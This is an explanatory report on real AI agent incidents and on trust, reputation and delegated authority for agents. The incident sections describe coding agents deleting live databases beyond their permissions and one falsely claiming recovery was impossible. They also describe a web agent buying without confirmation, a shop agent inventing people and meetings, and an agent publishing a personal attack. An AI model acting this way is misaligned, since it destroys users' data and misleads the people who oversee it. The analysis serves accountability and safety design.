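In the best-documented incidents, a model made a mistake and no safeguard stopped it from taking effect. Two coding agents deleted live company databases, a web agent bought eggs without asking, and an agent running a small shop wrote that it was a person. The best evidence from government and civic life concerns chatbots rather than agents. The chatbots took no action themselves, so they could cause harm only if someone followed their answers.

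| System | Assumption that failed | Error in the output | Weakness elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent (2025) | The agent will follow an order to change nothing | Deleted live data, then wrote that nobody could restore it | The agent could still change the live database |
| Cursor's coding agent at PocketOS (2026) | Work in a test environment can't harm live data | Deleted a storage volume without being asked | A key with excessive powers, immediate deletion, backups stored with the data |
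| Operator, OpenAI's web agent (2025) | The agent will ask before it buys | Placed an order when asked to find a price | The purchase could go through without confirmation |
| Claudius, Anthropic's shop agent (2025) | The agent will keep to its role and its decisions | Wrote that it was a person, and sold goods at a loss | Poor business tools and records |
| New York City's business chatbot (2023–2026) | Official advice is lawful and the same for everyone | Gave unlawful advice and varying answers | The city kept it online behind a disclaimer |
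| Seven chatbots and AI search tools (2026) | Voting information is accurate and current | Gave wrong or outdated answers | Not established |

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had worked with the agent for nine days and kept the app's database on Replit, according to a news report quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies despite Lemkin's "code and action freeze", Fortune (2025) reports. Lemkin also said the agent had fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist (2025).

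The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. But Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back, according to Vanlightly.

The model made two separate errors, and the second could have made the first permanent, because the backup worked but a user who believed the agent would not have tried it. The permissions also failed, since the agent could still delete live records during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

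PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), even though it had a separate test environment. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

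The agent needed a key to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for any action in the account. A single request deleted the live database within nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway stored on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

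Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had been unable to tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway said that it kept off-site disaster backups and would stop its interface from showing available backups as unavailable.

Railway's main change, announced on 1 May, was to make deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours (Railway, 2026). Abdelwahab explains in the company's post on the incident that its dashboard already offered this grace period. An agent that sent the equivalent request had none. Railway also began to reassess how narrowly customers can limit a key's powers. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

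Crane wrote his post before the recovery, while angry with both suppliers and already in touch with lawyers. Railway nevertheless confirms his central points, that the agent used a long-lived key with account-wide powers and that the deletion took effect immediately. His criticism of Cursor has less independent support. He had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but he doesn't establish why those guardrails failed to stop the deletion.

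The model made the initial mistake when it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, or at least didn't check. The same mistake would have produced an error message if the key had been limited to web domains, and Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon if there had been a 48-hour delay. He concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and what happened to both databases supports this conclusion.

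### A purchase without confirmation

In 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services. It then ordered a carton, which arrived at his door.

The order cost $31.43 and bypassed OpenAI's stated safeguard that users must confirm purchases, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The company promised to make confirmation requirements stricter and to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

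That reply suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model recognising when to ask. If so, a model that mistook a search for an order could also fail to ask the question that would have caught the mistake. A payment system that blocked every order until the user pressed a button would not have this weakness. Fowler's logins created a related problem, because an account that lets an agent look up delivery prices usually lets it spend money too.

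### The shop agent that wrote that it was a person

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a longer test of an agent in charge of money. For about a month in 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Its task was to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

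On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person, Sarah from Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon Simpsons. The next morning it offered to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

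The system prompt stated that Claudius was a digital agent, so the failure wasn't caused by an ambiguous prompt. In the Paul incident, an investigator traced the confusion to persona text that the harness had stopped sending. Anthropic found no comparable cause for the Claudius episode and says it doesn't understand what triggered it. It notes that some of the setup was misleading, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

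Claudius's business errors did more damage to its results. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee questioned its 25 per cent staff discount, given that nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In later conversations it did not stick to what it had announced earlier, and a shop would worry about the same inconsistency in Robin's promises.

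Anthropic attributed many of the errors to inadequate tools and instructions, and suggested that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It received a customer database, a better web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

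Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. But it also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. The account includes no repeat of the claim to be a person, but for the same reason we can't tell which change, if any, prevented one.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, Seymour Cash, another agent running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. This fits the earlier evidence that a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first.

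Claudius also remained easy to mislead. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, to act as a security officer. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the company's chief executive.

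People stepped in each time, and Claudius still had no direct access to a payment system for its own purchases. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick it, so it probably failed more often than it would have with ordinary shoppers. Some customers of a public shop would also try to trick it, though, and they would have a stronger motive.

### Chatbots that gave public information

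New York City launched a pilot chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners deal with city government (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). In 2024, reporters found that it was advising them to break the law. It said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

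*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported at the time that the city had left the chatbot online. The city improved some answers and added a warning not to use them as legal or professional advice (THE CITY, 2024). The warning left business owners to check the answers themselves, although the city had offered them the chatbot to make it easier to find out the rules.

The chatbot's answers remained inconsistent for almost two more years. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how auditors asked about business waste disposal and the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they asked the identical question again, it gave a detailed answer. Small changes in wording also mattered. A question about summer camps failed when it ended "for kid 5 year old" but succeeded when it ended "for 5 year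 old kid". The auditors warned that such differences could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

The auditors and the city's technology office also disagreed about how often the chatbot was right. The office reported accuracy above 95 per cent, using the number of prompts for which its system had recorded a question and response. The auditors instead used the number of questions asked and got between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025.

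User feedback gave an even wider range. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and 70 people rated an answer. Fifty of those ratings were negative, which is 71 per cent of ratings but about 2.3 per cent of questions. Neither percentage measures accuracy. The lower one counts every unrated answer as satisfactory, and the higher one is based on the few people who responded.

The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money.

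Even small errors in voting information can do harm. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which used questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9 per cent could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

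One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. These tools often draw on web pages, and the published rates don't separate the model's errors from errors in the pages it retrieved.

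A September test by ISD, a research organisation, gives similar figures for accuracy. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 6 per cent of answers to general questions in English as inaccurate and another 6 per cent as outdated. Two of these answers, both from Meta's Muse Spark, gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. ISD judged that all 12 per cent could mislead users and affect their ability to vote. That share is about twice the 5.9 per cent in the nonprofit's sample. ISD's headline figure of 29 per cent also includes incomplete and unclear answers.

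### What incident reports leave out

The voting tests counted good answers as well as bad ones, so they can give an error rate. Incident reports can't. If agents carry out *N* runs, a share *q* of them cause harm, and a share *r* of the harmful runs become public, then

number of reports = *N* × *q* × *r*

The same number of public reports can reflect very different failure rates. If one harmful run in ten becomes public, 20 reports in a year mean there were 200 harmful runs. The failure rate was 0.01 per cent if agents carried out 2 million runs that year, and 1 per cent if they carried out 20,000. A rise in reports could mean that agents had become more dangerous, that more people were using them, or that journalists had become more interested.

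Incident databases don't show how often agents cause harm. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both list the PocketOS deletion, but neither entry gives the number of comparable runs that ended safely. Anthropic's classification of nearly a million tool calls comes closer to providing a total for comparison, but it recorded how risky the calls appeared, not how many did harm.

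Entries can also become outdated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that reports significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. A total of losses from such entries would include data that PocketOS got back.

Reporting also favours dramatic failures that happen to people with an audience. Lemkin and Crane both posted about their deleted databases on X, and Fowler had a newspaper column. A customer whom Robin wrongly refused £40 might never learn of the mistake. Successes get even less attention, although Fowler did report that Operator kept him from falling for a misleading price from the cable company Comcast.

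A single case can show how an error leads to harm, even without a failure rate. Railway could see from one incident that its programming interface lacked the protection its dashboard had, and why the model had sent the request.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume. When Crane asked, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane presented this as a written confession. But a model generates its reply from its context, which by then included the rules, the record of the deletion and an accusing question. A plausible admission of guilt was a likely continuation of that text, whatever caused the deletion.

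Crane found that the rules quoted in the agent's reply were consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and his own project settings. Logs can also show whether the agent looked anything up before it acted, but not whether it "guessed", as it claimed, or whether Replit's agent "panicked", as that agent wrote to Lemkin.

Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this false explanation and went back to running the shop, and the invented meeting remained in its notes as the reason for the episode.

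## How do inconsistency and changes of identity affect trust?

Inconsistency makes it harder for people to judge how far they can rely on an agent, and a change of identity can separate an agent from the record they used to judge it. People rely less on a tool after they see it make errors, but in a 2026 experiment their reliance fell by much less than the errors warranted. Ratings are a poor substitute for experience if an agent can drop a bad record and start again. They work better when they are attached to the company behind the agent, because a company is harder to replace.

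### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, and trustworthiness is whether they deserve it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because of expectations about its ability, benevolence and integrity. A customer is vulnerable in this sense when she stops chasing her £40 because Robin has promised it.

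Over-reliance means trusting an agent more than it deserves, and under-reliance means trusting it less. Jason Lemkin would have over-relied on Replit's coding agent if he had believed its claim that nobody could recover his database. A clerk under-relies on an agent that is almost never wrong if they recalculate every refund it works out.

Doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it are separate things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments on AI errors by which of these they measure. A survey that measured only doubt would miss, for example, that a business owner might doubt a city chatbot's advice but follow it anyway because checking would take an afternoon.

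### Why experience can mislead

Most people judge an agent by a few interactions. Suppose many customers each give five tasks to an agent that succeeds at random on 80 per cent of runs. About 33 per cent of customers will see no failures, 41 per cent will see one, and 26 per cent will see two or more. The first group will probably trust the agent too much and the last group too little, although they all used the same agent.

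If the agent instead fails only on gift-card purchases, a customer who never uses a gift card may see only successes, and she is right to expect more successes. Experience is therefore a better guide when failures follow a pattern that the user can learn.

Inconsistency can also go unnoticed. New York City's auditors found the business chatbot's inconsistent answers by asking the same question twice, but someone who asked only once had no second answer to compare. An agent's stated confidence may not help either, since it often barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Hu and colleagues add that people treat fluent language as a sign of reliability, but a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones.

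### What people report and what they do

Unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study by Saffron Huang and colleagues. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Of these, 26.7 per cent raised unreliability, compared with 22.3 per cent for jobs and the economy and 21.9 per cent for the loss of human autonomy. One Brazilian employee described having to take photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong.

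The category covers false statements, invented citations and the work of checking answers, so it does not show how many people worry about inconsistency specifically. The interviews concerned AI in general, not agents. Participants were existing users who volunteered, and Claude also sorted their answers into categories. Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* raises the question of what research loses when software conducts interviews. The ranking is still useful evidence of what users worry about, but not of how the general public feels.

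These people used AI despite their worries, and 81 per cent said in the same interviews that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it. Measuring how much people rely on AI requires an experiment in which they have something to lose.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, ran an experiment with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This rule made it best for participants to bid what the chance was worth to them.

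If the tool kept succeeding at the rate a participant had seen, one use would be worth that rate multiplied by $0.50. Comparing this value with the average bid shows how closely reliance followed the evidence.

| Errors seen in ten tasks | Value of one use at that success rate | Average bid | Success rate that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
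| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

The value of the tool fell by 20 cents from the first group to the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Participants who had seen the best tool undervalued it most. Some of the underbidding may have been reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability. Participants who disliked risk would also bid less. Neither explains very well why bids differed so little between groups.

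Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to deter people more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. In both cases the errors fell on a recognisable type of task. The experiment did not include a tool that failed at random, so it can't show whether people would rely less on an inconsistent tool than on a predictable one with the same success rate.

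The tool made diagrams and took no action of its own, so the results may not apply to agents. Older experiments resemble agent use even less, since many tested advice with only two possible answers, such as whether a product was defective. Some found that people abandon software after small mistakes they would forgive in a human adviser, while others found that people prefer software to human judgement. Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear how far this research applies to agents that people use repeatedly and that produce whole documents or programs.

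### When a companion changes

An AI system's character is a large part of what some users rely on. In Anthropic's interviews, 6.1 per cent of participants named emotional support as what AI had already done for them. One bereaved woman said that Claude had unlimited patience to listen and that she had no friends or family to confide in.

Such users have sometimes protested when a company changed their chatbot. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Many users complained that a companion they had known for months had become cold or turned into someone else, and the company restored the feature for existing users the next month. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users who missed the older model's warmth protested, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers within days.

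In both cases, users kept their accounts but the system behaved differently. Someone who identifies a companion with its persona could reasonably feel that the companion was gone. But some users may have objected mainly to losing a feature, or a model that suited their work. Public complaints don't show what share of users felt a loss. Neither product was an agent that carried out tasks, but the owner of a personal agent such as a Dot could lose confidence in its work because its manner had changed, even if it made errors at the same rate as before.

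These users also learned that a company could change the character they relied on without asking them. If they lost trust, they may therefore have lost it in the company as much as in the chatbot.

### Why a bad record has to follow the seller

People who have never dealt with a seller often rely on its reputation. On eBay, buyers pay more to sellers with strong histories, as Hu and colleagues note, so a seller who cheats risks future income. That risk disappears if the seller can open a new account and trade as before. Buyers who know this have reason to distrust every newcomer, including the honest ones.

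Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice for software agents that sell services. An agent's rating and the length of its record together determine how much business it attracts. In each period it can serve customers honestly for a fee, or keep part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. If reputations change very slowly, the two choices are worth

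honesty = *fv*/(1 − *β*)

cheating = *θv* − *κ* + *βfv*₀/(1 − *β*)

where *v* is the business handled in each period, *f* is the fee as a share of that business, and *θ* is the share the agent can steal. The cost of a new identity is *κ*, and *v*₀ is the business that a new identity attracts. The discount factor *β* is the present value of one dollar received in the next period.

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of business a week and charges a 6 per cent fee. It could steal 70 per cent of one week's business and start again under a new identity, which would attract $10 of business a week. If *β* is 0.9, the $60 a week it earns by staying honest is worth $600 in total. Cheating brings in $700 at once and about $5 from later fees, minus the cost of the new identity. Cheating therefore pays if a new identity costs less than about $105.

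| Weekly business | Cost of a new identity | Deposit | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | None | $600 | $655 | Cheat |
| $1,000 | $150 | None | $600 | $555 | Stay honest |
| $400 | $50 | None | $240 | $235 | Stay honest |
| $1,000 | $50 | $100 | $570 | $555 | Stay honest |

The third row shows that a good reputation can increase the temptation to cheat. With these numbers, an agent that handles $400 a week does better by staying honest, while one that handles $1,000 does better by stealing. Customers could be wrong to take a long record of small sales as proof that a large payment is safe.

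In the last row, the agent forfeits a $100 deposit if it cheats. The deposit makes honesty the better choice, but tying up the money costs the agent $3 a week. Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits also reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its service, so they recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

The percentages are illustrative settings from the paper, not measurements of a market. The formulas also assume that the new identity's reputation never grows. An agent that could quickly rebuild its reputation would lose less by cheating. A more patient agent would lose more. If *β* were 0.95, honesty would be worth $1,200 and cheating about $661 with a $50 identity.

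### Ratings in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

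| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
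| Typical cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent never linked to a file describing the agent. Reserving a name early is legitimate, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are operating.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing the first payment into each reviewer's account and grouping accounts that shared a source. A shared source alone doesn't prove coordination, because one person or business may fund accounts for many others. But the largest groups also rated many agents in sequence with the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion. The exact percentages are less certain than the conclusion that manipulation was widespread.

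The registry's simple average makes manipulation easy. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating can move the average to any target *τ*:

required rating = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The registry accepts such a number because ratings have no fixed scale, and some reviewers used the rating field to record revenue in dollars. Limiting ratings to 100 would stop this attack, but one extra rating of 100 would still raise the typical agent's average to 90.

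At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can evade the rule with a second account. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified transaction and limiting the influence of accounts with a common source of funds.

The standard's designers expected other services to filter reviewers and calculate better scores than the raw average, which they did not intend as a trust score. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on the registry as it stood in May 2026, but not against every possible rating system.

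*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful system, Cairn, which lets agents rate tools and other agents. One completely negative rating only lowers a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.458. The weight of old ratings halves every three days, which suits agents whose model or instructions may change. In simulations, scores closely matched how often unreliable agents gave correct answers.

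That accuracy depended on most raters being honest. When the share of raters who gave everyone false negative ratings approached half, the system began to classify nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy. Flagged reviewers supplied more than nine in ten ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base, so a better formula alone would probably not have made those scores reliable.

The simulations also showed that when agents refused to deal with low-rated peers, the system almost stopped identifying liars, because nobody collected new evidence about those peers. A marketplace might therefore need to keep testing agents that its customers avoid.

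### Can an agent have a reputation of its own?

Hu and colleagues argue that better rating systems cannot solve the underlying problem. They say reputation works only if the rated party persists, behaves as its past predicts, deals with others repeatedly and loses something when punished. Both the rated party and the community must remember what happened. Others must also be able to observe the rated party's conduct and learn from its punishment, and new identities must be hard to obtain.

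They argue that language model agents lack this basis because their parts are replaceable. A rating belongs to a name or an account, while behaviour depends on the model, system prompt, tools and memory behind it. An operator could keep a well-rated name and switch to a cheaper model. It could also drop a badly rated name and run the same software under a new one. Someone else could imitate a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original.

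This is a good argument against treating a rating as permanent, but Hu and colleagues go too far when they call agents' reputation scores systematically misleading. Past results can be informative while an agent's configuration stays the same. Hu and colleagues also cite the experiments in *Agent Identity Evals* as direct support, although those experiments are early and limited.

Their requirement that the rated party feel punishment is also too strong. They point out that social exclusion activates brain regions involved in physical pain, and that a model's weights don't change when its agent receives a bad review. But in the model by Gatta and colleagues, reputation works through lost income alone. Whoever controls the agent and collects its fees can respond to that loss, whether or not the agent can.

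Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with constraints that operate before harm occurs. Software would monitor an agent's actions and stop the agent if it departed from its declared behaviour. Any change to the agent's configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Taken literally, this rule would mean that a shop that edits Robin's prompt every week could never build a record. They acknowledge that how finely to define a configuration is still an open question.

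### Reputation for the deployer

The simplest reply is to attach the reputation to the deployer. A customer who never receives her £40 can leave a bad review of the shop, and the review stays with the shop if it renames Robin or changes the model. The shop has premises, suppliers and regular customers, so starting again under another name would cost it far more than opening a new software account. It also has a reason to test each update, because its reputation will suffer if Robin gets worse.

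Model developers have reputations too. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) observes that people already judge agents by benchmark results and by what they hear about the underlying models. The shop can learn something about the model it rents from the developer's reputation, but less about how Robin will behave with the shop's instructions and tools.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator responsible works when people can identify the operator. But they object that long chains of delegation can leave the blame with someone who had little control, and that some agents may have no operator at all. They expect both situations to become more common. The operator is usually easy to identify for a shop's refund agent or a personal agent from a large company, so holding the operator responsible works for much of current commercial use.

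A deployer's overall rating can still be too broad, since its agent might handle retail refunds well and insurance claims badly. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose keeping separate records for each kind of work and giving more weight to results that experts have checked. In their example, an agent with 500 debugging jobs loses a security contract to one with 30 expert-reviewed security audits. They have not tested the design, but a deployer could apply the same idea by publishing results for each task and each version of its agent.

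None of this helps people who deal with an agent without knowing who runs it. In February 2026, an agent submitted code to an open-source project and then published a personal attack on the developer who rejected it, according to HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026). The developer, Scott Shambaugh, explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project leaves some simple tasks for newcomers to learn from. Experienced developers could finish these tasks faster, but they hope the newcomers will keep contributing. Shambaugh considers this effort "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". He also had more reputation at stake than the agent, which can be given a new name.

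## Can an action be traced to an agent and to the person behind it?

A company can trace an action to one agent, and to the person who authorised it, if the agent has its own credential and works within systems the company controls. Tracing is much harder when an agent signs in with its owner's account or passes work to agents at other organisations. Methods for tracing actions across organisations are mostly drafts and proposals.

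### What the shop's log shows today

Suppose the customer receives her £40 and asks her personal agent, Pip, to buy a new kettle from the same shop for no more than £50. Pip signs in with her password and orders one for £42. The shop's log might contain this entry:

```
time:    6 December 2026, 10:14
sub:     customer-8841
action:  buy one kettle, £42
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the account whose authority the request relies on. The entry would be identical if she had placed the order herself, so if three kettles arrived, nobody could tell from the log whether she or Pip had made the mistake.

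Services often log agents' requests in this way, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in online. Older automation causes less confusion. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, observe that scripts usually do a limited, predictable job for a known owner, whereas an agent may sign in once and then take thousands of actions across several services. Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest to detect, because they click the same buttons as a person and bypass the controls that services apply to other software.

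### One purchase with delegated authority

Authenticated delegation lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version based on two existing protocols, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets someone allow a calendar app to read their airline bookings without sharing their airline password. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is.

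Both protocols use tokens, which here means small signed files rather than fragments of text. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that others can check. The kettle purchase would then take five steps:

1. The customer signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and receives an ID token that identifies her.
2. She registers Pip with the provider. Pip gets an agent-ID token containing a unique identifier and, if needed, a description of what Pip can do. Pip's maker could handle this step automatically.
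3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens. It permits Pip to buy one kettle from this shop for up to £50 before 6 p.m.
4. Pip presents the tokens. The shop checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether a £42 kettle is within the limits.
5. The shop charges the card it already holds for her and logs both identities.

If someone changed £50 to £500 after she signed, the signature check would fail. The log entry would now look like this:

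```
time:    6 December 2026, 10:14
sub:     customer-8841
act:     pip-instance-27
grant:   one kettle, up to £50, expires 18:00
action:  buy one kettle, £42
```

The "act" (actor) field names the agent that used the customer's authority. If three kettles arrived now, the log would show that Pip had ordered them and that the customer had permitted only one.

The shop enforces the price limit, so the limit doesn't depend on Pip following an instruction. South and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for flight bookings, rather than giving the agent a card number and telling it to keep to a budget.

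People don't usually write permissions as exact rules. A customer might ask for "a decent kettle for under fifty quid". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such requests into structured rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. The model may translate a request wrongly, and the user may miss the error. Software can enforce the price and the choice of shop, but whether a kettle is "decent" is still a matter of judgement.

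### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of information that help others decide whether to deal with an agent and whom to approach if something goes wrong.

| Mechanism | What it provides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | A link from an agent or its actions to a person or company | Pip acts for customer 8841 | A leak could expose the person |
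| Certification | A claim about the agent that someone has checked | An auditor confirms that Pip deletes addresses after use | The auditor may be careless, or the claim may be out of date |
| Agent ID | A unique identifier for one instance, with links to other information about it | pip-instance-27 | Someone could steal it or use it to choose a target |

Identity binding doesn't have to make a customer's name public, just as a car's number plate doesn't display the driver's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in some criminal investigations.

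A certificate is only as reliable as the company that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from it. No one can certify some useful claims, such as that an agent will never break a safety rule. Buyers also need a certificate less when they can test the work directly, for example by running a program the agent wrote.

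An agent ID could connect an agent's actions across separate services. An OAuth token normally works with one service, so it can't show that the agent that placed a false order at the kettle shop did the same at three others. An agent ID could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Without that link, someone could hide a harmful task by dividing it among sub-agents so that each piece looks innocent.

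### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose Pip asks another company's shopping agent to find the kettle, and the shopping agent uses a third company's agent to pay. The shop now deals with an agent that the customer has never heard of. South argues that the shop must be able to verify the whole path back to her, and that permissions should narrow at each step. She might allow Pip to buy any kettle for up to £50. Pip could then allow the shopping agent to spend up to £45 at this shop, and the shopping agent could allow a single payment of £42. If *Sₖ* is the set of actions permitted at step *k*, then

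*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂

so no agent can pass on a power that it did not receive. The log can record the chain by placing one "act" field inside another, with the most recent agent first:

```
sub:  customer-8841
act:  payment-agent-3
      act:  shopping-agent-12
            act:  pip-instance-27
```

An agent can narrow a permission in two main ways. It can ask a central server for a more limited token, which adds a delay but makes the permission easier to cancel. With other kinds of token, it can add restrictions itself without contacting anyone. The second method suits groups of agents that change quickly, but if the customer cancels Pip's permission, the payment agent may still hold a token that works. South calls this problem largely unsolved.

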